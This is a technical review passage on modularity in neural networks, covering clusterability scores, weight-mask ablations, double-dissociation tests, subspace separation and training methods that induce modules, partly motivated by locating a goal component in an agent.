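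These tests can show that a cluster differs from random neurons, but not what it does. Hod and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method as a screen for groups that deserve a closer look. Their shorter workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), makes the stronger claim that image classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The figures for typical clusters fit the more modest view better. Filan's thesis also takes that view, noting that not all the groups found are important and coherent. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, concludes that dividing networks into modules after training has had very limited success.

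### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. Unlike in the networks above, each transformer layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results to it, so a neuron can directly affect another many layers later. Clustering the whole network as a chain of adjacent layers therefore doesn't make sense. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to a single weight matrix at a time, with its inputs and outputs as the two sides of the graph.

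They also replaced the n-cut with a simpler score, the share of the squared weights that lie inside clusters:

C = (sum of wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / (sum of all wᵢⱼ²)

With k clusters, a random division gives a C of about 1/k. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results. Golechha and colleagues describe the clusters as highly enmeshed, since 40% of the squared weight crosses between them. Increasing the number of clusters lowered C further. Grouping weights that changed together during training, instead of using their final values, helped only slightly.

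This result is compatible with the 2021 result because the two studies set different standards. The shuffle test shows whether a network has more structure than a random arrangement of the same weights. Golechha and colleagues asked whether the clusters were independent enough to study alone. A network can easily pass the first standard and fail the second. Their baseline is also more lenient than a shuffle. A random division scores 1/k, but the clustering algorithm searches for a good division and would probably find one above 0.5 even in shuffled weights. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence even for the limited structure it seems to show.

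Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the weights between clusters. This made the clusters more separate in their weights, but no more specialised by task than those in ordinary networks. In image classifiers, some clusters were necessary and sufficient for recognising particular classes, with or without the penalty. The language model Gemma, trained on chemistry problems, showed hardly any specialisation in either case.

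The shared list creates another problem for any graph of a transformer's weights. A layer can write a piece of information as a pattern across many entries of the list, and later layers can read that pattern. Little in the design requires each entry to hold only one piece of information. Two streams of information could therefore use the same entries and stay entirely separate, but a graph whose nodes are entries would show them as mixed together.

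### What the weights leave out

A network's weights alone may not show that its functions are separate. In the model of Friedlander and colleagues, the unwanted effects in the tangled two-protein network cancel, so it behaves exactly like a modular network with a single connection of strength 1 from each signal to its own protein, and from that protein to its own gene.

If each signal is grouped with its own protein and gene, the modular network has an n-cut of 0. In the tangled network, each group has a volume of 10 and outgoing edges with a total weight of 4, so the n-cut is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, close to the 1 expected when a structureless network is split into two equal groups. The graph also represents the tangled network's two weights of −1 as 1, which removes the signs that make the effects cancel. The high score is accurate for the individual proteins, since disabling either one harms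 both genes. But signal 1 always changes the proteins in the direction (1, −1) and signal 2 in the direction (−1, 2), and each gene responds to only one of these directions. The two signals therefore occupy separate subspaces, which the n-cut does not detect.

The graph also treats every connection as though it were in use. A weight affects the network only when its input neuron is active, and some neurons rarely are. MNIST digits are centered in the image, so a pixel in the corner is almost always blank. A strong weight from such a pixel counts towards the volume of its group but carries almost no signal. Conversely, a modest weight can matter a great deal if its input neuron is often strongly active. Measures based on activations avoid this problem, but they depend on which inputs the researchers choose.

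The largest limitation of using weights to look for a goal component is that they stay the same while the network runs. An agent that can head for any of several targets, depending on what it has just seen, must keep the current target in its activations, since nothing else in it changes. Clusters in its weights might show where that information could be stored, but they would be the same whichever target the agent was pursuing. Nothing in the graph would distinguish a cluster that held the target from one that detected walls.

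## Finding modules by disabling parts of trained networks

Researchers can disable part of a network to learn what they can't tell from its weights alone, such as whether a cluster of neurons holds an agent's target or detects walls. Hod and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out groups of neurons, then disabled them to see which abilities suffered. Researchers can also start with an ability and search for the parts it needs.

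Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, 2020) looked for modules by disabling individual weights. They argue that neurons are too coarse a unit because one neuron can simply pass along signals for several abilities, each of which uses different weights.

### Learning which weights an ability needs

Csordás and colleagues train a network on its whole task and then freeze its weights. They choose a sub-task, such as only the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication, and give every weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ that is either on (1) or off (0). The switch is on with probability

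σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

where lᵢ is an adjustable number. The network now runs with wᵢbᵢ in place of each wᵢ, and gradient descent adjusts only the lᵢ to minimise

error on the sub-task + α Σᵢ lᵢ

Every switch starts with a probability of 0.9 of being on. The second term pushes every lᵢ down. If the sub-task doesn't need a weight, its lᵢ keeps falling until the switch is almost always off. If the sub-task does need the weight, turning the switch off raises the error, which pushes lᵢ back up. At the end, Csordás and colleagues keep the weights whose probability is above one half. The list of weights to keep and drop is called a mask.

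The switches have only two settings because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes. But a jump from on to off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method treats each switch as a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. If the penalty strength, α, is too low, the mask keeps weights the sub-task doesn't need, and abilities seem to overlap more than they do. If α is too high, the mask drops weights the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues increase α on the full task until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

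An inverted mask ablates exactly the weights that the sub-task needs and keeps all the others. If the network retains a different ability, that ability did not depend on the removed weights.

### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

Csordás and colleagues look for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and module reuse, where it applies the same weights wherever it needs the same function.

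To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. To test for reuse, they trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The networks could have used the same weights for both sums. The researchers tested feedforward networks, in which signals flow only forwards, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. The feedforward networks received one pair of numbers at a time.

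All the networks were essentially perfect before the ablations, and guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights removed | Feedforward network afterwards | LSTM afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | Addition 13%, multiplication 69% | Addition 2%, multiplication 6% |
| Those for multiplication | Addition 20%, multiplication 17% | Addition 1%, multiplication 2% |
| Those for a + b | a + b 20%, c + d 94% | a + b 2%, c + d 100% |
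| Those for c + d | a + b 92%, c + d 21% | a + b 99%, c + d 2% |

Adding and multiplying did not show a double dissociation. In the feedforward network, removing the weights for addition left multiplication partly working, but removing the weights for multiplication ruined both. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights ruined both operations. Csordás and colleagues still see some tendency to specialise, because the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers.

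The networks had learned addition twice, using almost entirely separate weights for the two sums. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two abilities share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the abilities are. A double dissociation therefore shows that two abilities rely on separate parts, but those parts may do the same thing.

Because each sum had its own inputs and outputs, removing the weights for a + b also cut its input and output connections. To control for this, Csordás and colleagues removed only hidden-layer weights and kept the input and output weights that the full task needed. In the LSTM, removing the hidden-layer weights for a + b left accuracy at 16% on a + b and 97% on c + d. The feedforward network also showed a separation, but its accuracy on c + d fell to 62%.

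The researchers then repeated the test with all the input and output weights in place. Both sums stayed about 90% correct, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The networks apparently contained spare hidden weights that could do the same job. A mask identifies one set of weights that is enough for an ability, but the network may keep the ability without that set. The same could happen with a goal, so failing to remove one would not show that researchers had looked in the wrong place.

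The masks also changed which operation the feedforward network performed. With only the weights for addition, it tended to add the numbers even when the input called for multiplication. In the same situation, the LSTM mostly gave numbers that were neither the sum nor the product.

### Commands and images

Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse in language, using SCAN, a set of simple commands that the network must translate into sequences of moves. For example, "jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, then learned a mask from a reduced set in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other actions still appeared in combinations. If a network has a general rule for "twice", the mask should keep it because the other actions need it, and "jump twice" should still work. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations dropped sharply.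 In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the move "JUMP".

They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than reusable rules. The evidence for this is weaker than in the arithmetic experiments. Even a network with a general rule may need a connection that links "jump" to the rule. The reduced set never uses that connection, so the mask could remove it and leave the rule intact. The same doubt applies to the finding that masks learned on easy mathematics problems, such as sorting short lists, did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules.

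In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues used masks to find weights that served a single class. They trained a mask on CIFAR-10 photographs with one class left out, then tested the masked network on all ten classes. Performance on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a large ResNet, while performance on the other classes hardly fell. Without the weights for "airplane", the network mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which often have the same blue background. Dropout made the small network depend more on these class-specific weights, consistent with its effect on clusterability.

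Hod and colleagues found almost no specialisation by class when they disabled clusters, but this is compatible with the mask result. A mask can pick weights from anywhere in the network, whether or not they are strongly connected to one another. Weights that matter only for airplanes could therefore be scattered across many clusters, forming a functional module but not a structural one.

### Whether a mask finds an ability or creates it

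Searching over millions of switches that turn weights on or off might create an ability that the trained network did not have. Csordás and colleagues base this concern on work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that masking weights can make even an untrained network with random weights perform a task to some extent.

To test whether a mask had assembled a new way of computing the answer, the researchers applied it to only about half of a network's layers and left the others whole. If it had, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the untouched ones. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a very large feedforward network that computed two sums, where the mask may have cut spare pathways in half.

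Csordás and colleagues checked the reliability of the masks in two other ways. When they repeated the search on the same image classifier, about 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both. To test whether the method could detect reuse, they edited a network so that its hidden layers could not tell the two sums apart. The masks for the two sums then shared nearly all their hidden weights, which makes it more credible that the unedited networks had two adders.

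### Networks that learn many tasks

Networks trained on many tasks have more abilities that researchers can try to separate. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 small tasks like those used in experiments on animals. One input specified which task to perform. The network then received one or two stimuli and, in most tasks, responded by indicating a direction. For each neuron, the team measured how much its activity varied across the stimuli of each task, reasoning that a neuron whose activity doesn't vary carries no information about the stimulus.

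The neurons in networks of 256 softplus neurons formed a dozen or so clusters, each active in a particular set of tasks. In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to ignore one, which was different in each task. Disabling one group of neurons ruined one of these tasks and left the other intact, and disabling a second group did the reverse. Disabling a third group harmed every task that required a decision between stimuli. So the network had a separate part for selecting each kind of stimulus and a common part for deciding.

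The input that names the task resembles a goal component in that a small set of weights leading from it determined which task the network performed, while the network's skills stayed the same. Networks that already knew related tasks could learn a new one when the team trained only these weights. But the experimenter supplied the instruction, so the network didn't have to work out or remember its task.

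The number of clusters depended heavily on the curve f that the neurons used. The team trained 256 networks with different combinations of settings and counted the clusters in each. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU neurons had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh neurons, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative outputs with zero, had two, the fewest that the counting method could return. No other setting made as much difference, and the team did not know why f mattered so much.

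### Shared patterns of activity

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how activity in such networks changes over time. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same for as long as the input does. Some fixed points attract nearby activity and others repel it. They call an arrangement of fixed points a dynamical motif when it does one job and recurs in several tasks.

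To remember a direction, for example, the network forms a ring of fixed points that together represent all possible directions. The stimulus moves the activity towards one point on the ring, and the activity stays there after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network to respond in the remembered direction in one task and in the opposite direction in another. Both tasks used the same ring, but a given stimulus sent the activity to a different place in each, so the ring stored the direction of the response, not the stimulus. To check that there was only one ring, they changed the task input from one task to the other in small steps and saw the fixed points move smoothly from one arrangement to the other.

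Driscoll and colleagues expected that small networks might share motifs across tasks because they had few neurons. But networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, shared them too. This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned addition separately for each of two sums. The results may differ because Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all had the same stimulus inputs and outputs, whereas the two sums had separate ones.

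They also trained networks on 15 tasks and found that disabling a cluster of neurons harmed the tasks whose motif relied on it. Removing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, because that cluster helped turn the stored direction into an output. Removing a cluster active in the "opposite direction" tasks hardly changed the fixed points that the ordinary tasks used.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in 20 networks that each learned five tasks about choosing between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, used a subspace almost at right angles to the others.

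### Why the shape of the curve changes the verdict

Driscoll and colleagues explain the difference between softplus and tanh networks by the need to keep tasks from interfering. Two patterns of activity interfere least when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. For patterns a and b, this means that

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ = 0

Softplus neurons never have negative outputs, so the terms in the dot product of two activity patterns cannot cancel. The dot product is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. Making two tasks' patterns orthogonal therefore gives the tasks different neurons, though only approximately, because a softplus output is never exactly zero. A penalty on activity, which Driscoll and colleagues also used, adds to this effect. Tanh neurons can have negative outputs, so orthogonal patterns can share neurons. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)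 = 0, yet both patterns use both neurons.

Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in tanh networks, but the groupings did not correspond to individual neurons. Someone who examined only individual neurons would therefore call the softplus networks modular and the tanh networks not modular, even if both kept the tasks equally separate.

The explanation may be incomplete, because the version of tanh without negative outputs should also have produced clusters but mostly did not in the 2019 experiments. The 2019 team instead suspected that clustering depends on whether the function levels off at high inputs, as tanh does, or keeps rising, as softplus and ReLU do. For tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues also relied on similarities in activity and did not show that disabling a subspace harms one task and spares another.

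### Three definitions of a module

Saha and colleagues provided that test for tanh networks. They define three increasingly permissive kinds of module. Under the strictest definition, two tasks are separate if they rely on different neurons. Under the middle one, they are separate if some rotation of the axes puts each task in its own block of coordinates. A rotation mixes neurons but preserves lengths and angles. The most permissive definition allows invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the activity, but limits how unevenly they stretch it.

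A network with two neurons shows why a rotation may not be enough to separate two tasks. Suppose x = a + b and y = b, where a is the answer to task A and b is the answer to task B. The network reads A's answer as x − y and B's answer as y. Disabling x harms only A, but disabling y harms both, because A's answer also depends on y. No rotation separates the tasks, because the only direction whose removal spares B is (1, 0), the only one whose removal spares A is (1, 1), and these are not at right angles. The linear map that replaces x with x − y and leaves y unchanged separates them completely.

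For each definition, Saha and colleagues searched for a change of coordinates with one block for each task and a third for everything else. During the search, they also trained a linear readout on each task's block so that the block alone would contain enough information to perform its task. They then disabled one block at a time while the original network ran on 500 new trials per task.

Their score for double dissociation is

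DDI = max( min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the falls in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and c₁ and c₂ are the falls when the other task's block is missing. The score subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect. The LSTM that computed two sums would score 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, while the feedforward network that added and multiplied would score 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03. A score of 0 means that the larger side effect was at least as large as the smaller intended effect, but it does not show how much larger.

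On the two unrelated tasks, responding opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli, the tanh networks scored 0.00 for separate neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map. Searching for a better choice of neurons raised the score for separate neurons only to 0.08. The softplus networks scored 0.59 for separate neurons, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a linear map. The softplus networks were therefore separable on all three definitions, while the tanh networks were separable only after a rotation or linear map had mixed their neurons.

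Rotating the axes sometimes fails too. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on noisy evidence about motion and colour at once, with a signal indicating which to report. Choosing neurons and rotating the axes both scored near zero, while linear maps scored about 0.28 with only 15 of the 256 dimensions assigned to each task. In a typical set of results, removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, but accuracy on colour only to 84%. Guessing is right half the time, so the score could hardly have exceeded 0.37, and 0.28 is about three quarters of that.

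These networks also show that being able to read information from a part of a network does not mean the network uses that part. Saha and colleagues found one direction in the activity that predicted the strength of the motion well, and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on it to make its choice.

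### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues extended the search to image classifiers and language models, but used a weaker test. For images, they looked for one subspace that represents what a picture shows and another for its artistic style. They trained the map on photographs redrawn in many styles, then checked which held-out pictures lay closest together in each subspace.

In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style subspace found 16 times as many neighbours of the same style as the content subspace, which found about five times as many neighbours with the same content as the style subspace. When the search could only sort neurons, both ratios were close to 1, meaning that style and content were not separated. The ResNets were an exception, since even linear maps barely separated style from content in them.

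Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in language models by finding a subspace for each. They scored the separation from 0, where both subspaces are equally good at finding sentences with matching grammar (or meaning), to 1, where only the intended subspace finds them. In GPT-2 XL, sorting neurons into the two subspaces scored 0.00 for both grammar and meaning, while a linear map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

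These tests measure retrieval without disabling any part of the models. They show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately. The motion and colour directions are a reason not to infer the second from the first. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether a classifier stops recognising objects while still judging textures.

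### How much freedom the search has

A linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and a search with that much freedom might create the separation instead of finding it. Parts of the procedure also favour high scores, because Saha and colleagues started the search for a rotation from the best choice of neurons and the search for a linear map from the best rotation. During training, they kept whichever version did best on an approximate measure of dissociation. The rise in scores from neurons to rotations to linear maps is therefore partly a product of the method. The linear scores of 0.47 and 0.70 are also best cases, since they match the highest scores across all the settings tried.

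Several controls limit this worry. Saha and colleagues scored the maps on new trials. They also compared each learned map for the motion and colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in random directions. The learned maps averaged 0.261 and the random ones 0.0009. Learning new maps after shuffling the correct answers gave 0.010.

The shuffled answers are a weak control because nothing in the network's activity predicts them, so a search for them has to fail. A harder test is whether a map can separate two abilities that the network computes together. Saha and colleagues tried this with two more pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks required comparing two stimuli, but one added a delay between them. In the other, one task added a second kind of stimulus that the network had to ignore. Even with the best settings, the score never exceeded 0.052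 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

Saha and colleagues found the same with pictures. No map could separate the exact content of a digit's picture from the digit's identity, since the content determines the identity. Shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation they had found in Swin-Base. These failures are the best evidence that the method doesn't find modules where none exist, although Saha and colleagues ran all of the controls.

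The failures also affect how to test for a goal component. To reach a target, an agent needs both a representation of the target and the skill of getting there, much as comparing two stimuli after a delay requires both memory and the ability to compare. Removing the skill would stop the agent from reaching its target even if the target were represented in a separate part. A double-dissociation score could therefore be zero for an agent that has a goal component. The informative test is to remove only the candidate part and measure the agent's skills on tasks that don't depend on that goal.

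## Training experiments that try to produce modules

Researchers can change how they train a network so that modules form, instead of searching for modules after training. If they can do this reliably, they might also be able to put a goal in a part of the network they chose in advance.

### Changing the objective without telling the network

Kashtan and Alon's switching goals can be adapted directly to gradient descent by repeatedly changing the training objective while keeping its sub-problems the same. The only signal the network receives of a change is a rise in its error, and gradient descent then has to update some of the weights. Modules should help if they confine these updates to a small part of the network.

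Training on many tasks at once puts a different pressure on the network, because an input usually names the current task, so one set of weights can serve every task and only the activations differ between them. Vedovati and Ching, in *Synergistic Pathways of Modulation Enable Robust Task Packing Within Neural Dynamics*, point out that a network needs some mechanism like this to handle different tasks. Without it, a network whose objective changes too quickly for its weights to follow settles on a compromise. For example, if the objective alternates between x + y and x − y and training minimises squared error, the best single answer is their average, x, so the network would learn to ignore y.

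The 2022 team that failed to repeat the retina result published a list of suggested projects, including an experiment with a changing task. The network sees two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side and must output ax + by, where a and b change during training and never appear in the input. A reader of the list tried a small version with a network whose second-to-last layer had two neurons, enough to hold one digit each. In one condition, the network trained on x + y for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). In the other, the reader drew new values of a and b every 10 epochs from the non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8, chosen at random, and set both to 1 for the last 10 epochs so that both conditions ended with the same objective.

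To measure modularity, the reader replaced one digit with a random one, kept the other, and compared the activations before (v) and after (w):

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

In a network with a separate part for each digit, the part for the unchanged digit would stay the same, so a low value suggests modules. The value was about 0.68 over four runs with the fixed objective and about 0.55 over roughly four runs with the changing one. In one or two other runs with a changing objective, the network failed to predict anything. This may be because a and b average zero, so a network that can't adapt to the changes does best by always answering 0.

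The reader concluded that changing the objective has some effect, but could not tell whether a drop of about 20% was large, and was rightly dissatisfied with the measure. Rotating a layer's activity changes none of the lengths in the formula, so a network that mixes both digits in every neuron but keeps them in separate subspaces scores the same as one with two separate groups of neurons. The value also falls if the activations merely share a large constant component.

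The task doesn't require separate neurons either. The two neurons before the output could hold x and y, or they could hold x + y and x − y, because

ax + by = ((a + b)/2)(x + y) + ((a − b)/2)(x − y)

In both cases gradient descent can adapt to new values of a and b by changing two output weights. These weights are the only part of the network specific to the objective, like the output threshold in the retina networks. Changing the objective therefore rewards a network for keeping both digits recoverable, which a fixed objective of x + y does not, but it doesn't reward giving each digit its own neurons.

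### Many tasks and too few neurons

In the larger experiments, the network is told which task to do. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks of 16 to 64 neurons on up to 20 of the cognitive tasks that the neuroscientists used in 2019. They calculated Q from the sizes of the recurrent weights. With 64 neurons, the number of tasks made no apparent difference to Q. With 25 or 16 neurons, networks that learned more tasks were more modular, and those that learned only three were much less modular. The small networks also performed worse, because they had too little capacity for all the tasks.

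Wu and Gu interpret modules as an adaptation to many demands on few neurons. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that scarce neurons and connections encourage specialisation. But a network in this situation could also raise its raw Q by developing a few very large weights.

Adding connections gradually also increased modularity. Wu and Gu started with 84 unconnected neurons and added 10 connections after every 500 training batches until there were 800, about 11% of those possible. These networks ended up more modular than networks that had 800 connections from the start, whether the rule for placing connections favoured short distances, ignored distance or combined the two approaches.

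A longer study from Wu's group, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compared learning one task, learning many tasks together and learning them incrementally. Incremental learning produced the most modular networks, which also performed best after pruning. According to Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, the group also reported in its 2026 publication that networks learned better when they kept the learned pattern of connections but started again with new weights, especially if they were small, so the pattern itself was useful. Introducing tasks one after another resembles switching goals more than simultaneous training does, but the tasks here are skills to acquire, and none of these experiments identified a part of the network that chooses among them.

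### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced modules without changing the objective at all. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different randomly generated function of one input, so the ideal network would consist of four independent strands. During training they added random noise to each activation h, with a variance of

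σ² |h|^α

When α = 0, the noise is equally strong at every level of activity (additive noise). When α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to the activity, as in some biological neurons. When α = 2, its standard deviation grows in proportion to the activity.

Networks trained with no noise or additive noise mixed the four inputs together. Networks trained with α = 1 or α = 2 formed four modules. For a network with a single hidden layer, Qian and colleagues derived the extra error that the noise causes:

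ΔL = σ² Σ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. When α = 0 the activations drop out, leaving the ordinary penalty on squared weights, which is no lower for separate neurons than for a rotated mixture of them.

A network with two signals, a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows how activity-dependent noise can favour separation. A modular hidden layer has one neuron for each signal, while a mixed one has neurons for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which the output layer unmixes. The squared output weights add up to 2 in both designs, so additive noise causes the same error in both. But a − b can be negative, and a ReLU neuron turns negative totals into 0 (the leaky version Qian and colleagues used shrinks them to a tenth). The second mixed neuron therefore needs an added constant of 1/√2 to stay positive, which makes it more active and so noisier. With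 α = 2, the extra error from activity-dependent noise averages 0.67σ² in the modular design and 1.17σ² in the mixed one.

A linear neuron needs no such constant, and without it the two designs have the same extra error. This agrees with a control in which Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with α = 2 and found no modules. They also found that ReLU neurons, unlike tanh neurons, promoted modularity. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but a higher test error, and σ = 0.1 was close to the best compromise.

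A penalty on the product of squared outgoing weights and activations had effects similar to those of noise, but without the randomness. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear still grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. The network computes all four functions for every input, so it has modules for sub-problems but no goal that could be located in one of them.

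### Penalties that remove weights

Shi and colleagues tested whether a sparsity penalty can separate tasks in a network that learns several at once. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to compute five functions of two inputs, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The networks computed all five functions for every input, and each function had its own group of output neurons.

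To see what each weight did, they silenced weights one at a time and recorded how much each of the five answers changed. They calculated a specialisation score, which is high when each important weight mainly affects one function. In the deepest of the three weight layers, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. An even stronger penalty gave about the same score. The first layer never became strongly specialised.

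Penalising the squares of weights led to less specialisation in the deeper layers than penalising their absolute size. The absolute penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, whereas the squared penalty mainly shrinks them. The result matches the finding that additive noise, which acts as a penalty on squared weights, produces no modules.

In another test, Shi and colleagues kept only the weights that mattered most for one function and silenced the others. The reduced network still computed that function well but did worse on the other functions. When the full network was trained with a strong penalty, the reduced network needed far fewer weights to match it. They compared each reduced network with the full network it came from, so this result doesn't show whether the penalty made the full network less accurate. They found similar task-specific weights in a small transformer and in networks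 trained on logical rules or pairs of digit images. They also reconnected some of the extracted parts by a different route and recovered one of the learned composite calculations without retraining.

The high score in the deepest layer may partly reflect the separate outputs. Csordás and colleagues found that networks used different weights for two identical sums when each sum had its own inputs and outputs. In Shi and colleagues' networks, the deepest layer is closest to the five groups of output neurons, so a penalty that removes weak connections could easily divide that layer by output group. Training with shared outputs and an input that specifies the function would test this and also require the network to use a representation of its current task.

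A restriction on the signs of weights can have a similar effect. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), recurrent networks follow Dale's principle, a rule from biology that each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it feeds. Across a set of cognitive tasks, these networks had sparser recurrent weights than the baseline networks and were more modular by two clustering methods. In a task with two possible answers, neurons that favoured the same answer excited one another and inhibited the others. The groups corresponded to the network's possible answers, not to different objectives.

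### Modules that compete for inputs

Modules can also specialise if they compete to process each input. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained an image classifier with three convolutional stages and three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They divided one or two of these hidden layers into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, the most active module stayed on and the others output zero.

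Left to itself, this competition can collapse, because a module that wins slightly more often also gets more training and wins even more. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added a term to the training objective:

(average uncertainty about the module for each image) − (uncertainty about the module over all images)

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 0 when one module is certain to win and log 4 ≈ 1.39 when four modules are equally likely to win. If every image goes to the same module, both parts are 0, so the total is 0. If every image is equally likely to go to any module, the total is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. The total is lowest, at −1.39, when each image has a clear winner and the four modules win equally often. The term doesn't use the image labels, which are used only in the ordinary classification error.

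On 100 classes from ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, and some modules responded mainly to dogs or vehicles, for example. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the modules on during training and selected one only afterwards, the modules still specialised but depended on each other and did not work well alone. These modules separate kinds of input, and the classifier has the same objective whichever one is active.

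### Rewarding separate clusters directly

A more direct method puts a measure of modularity into the training objective. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) defined a clusterability score, the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. They subtracted this score, usually multiplied by 40, from the error that training minimises. They assigned neurons to equal-sized clusters arbitrarily before training, because clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage.

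A transformer with one layer learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) with no loss of performance and with all of its weight inside clusters. The method was also applied to GPT-2 small, a language model, during fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. It acted on the weights into and out of the neurons in each layer, and in many layers it could raise clusterability substantially before performance suffered. With four clusters, most of the model's correct predictions needed only one or two, while a version fine-tuned without the extra term often needed three or four.

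On CIFAR-10, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. The new objective may not have caused this, since the group also found such clusters in ordinary networks. Rossigneux and Haroun argue that this kind of objective lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. The objective rewards only the position of the weights, so training can still spread each task across several clusters.

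In a transformer, separate clusters can also exchange information through the shared list. A goal could therefore influence all of them even if no weight directly connected the clusters.

### Reinforcement-learning agents with a connection cost

All the networks above compute answers. An agent also has to choose actions to reach something, which makes it possible to see whether modules divide its skills or its goals. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave agents a connection cost like the one in the evolved networks of Clune and colleagues. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, a form of training that uses rewards instead of correct answers. The network that chose actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each connection with weight w and length d added

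λ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

to the training objective, where λ sets the strength of the cost and dₛ adjusts how much length matters. Under the logarithm, one weight of 2 costs less than two weights of 1 at the same length, so training tends to concentrate weight in few connections.

Soligo and colleagues also periodically swapped the positions of the most strongly connected neurons when this reduced the connection cost. The networks were less modular without the swaps, or when the penalty ignored connection length. Béna and Goodman note that two earlier studies also needed another technique besides a connection cost to produce modules. *Growing Brains* applied a related method, brain-inspired modular training, to a recurrent network, and neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another.

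The agents moved around small grids, and their inputs gave each object's position relative to the agent. The table shows the costs at the penalty strength where modules first appeared.

| Task | Fall in average return | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid with three moving obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| The same kind of task on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.8% | 89% |

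On the flat grids, one module controlled left and right moves and another controlled up and down moves. The agent on the three-dimensional grid also had a module for forward and backward moves. Soligo and colleagues tested this by setting all the weights in a module to −50, which effectively disables it. Disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one agent on the three-dimensional grid, and up and down moves by 95% in one key-seeking agent. The separation was weaker in a less heavily penalised key-seeking agent, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

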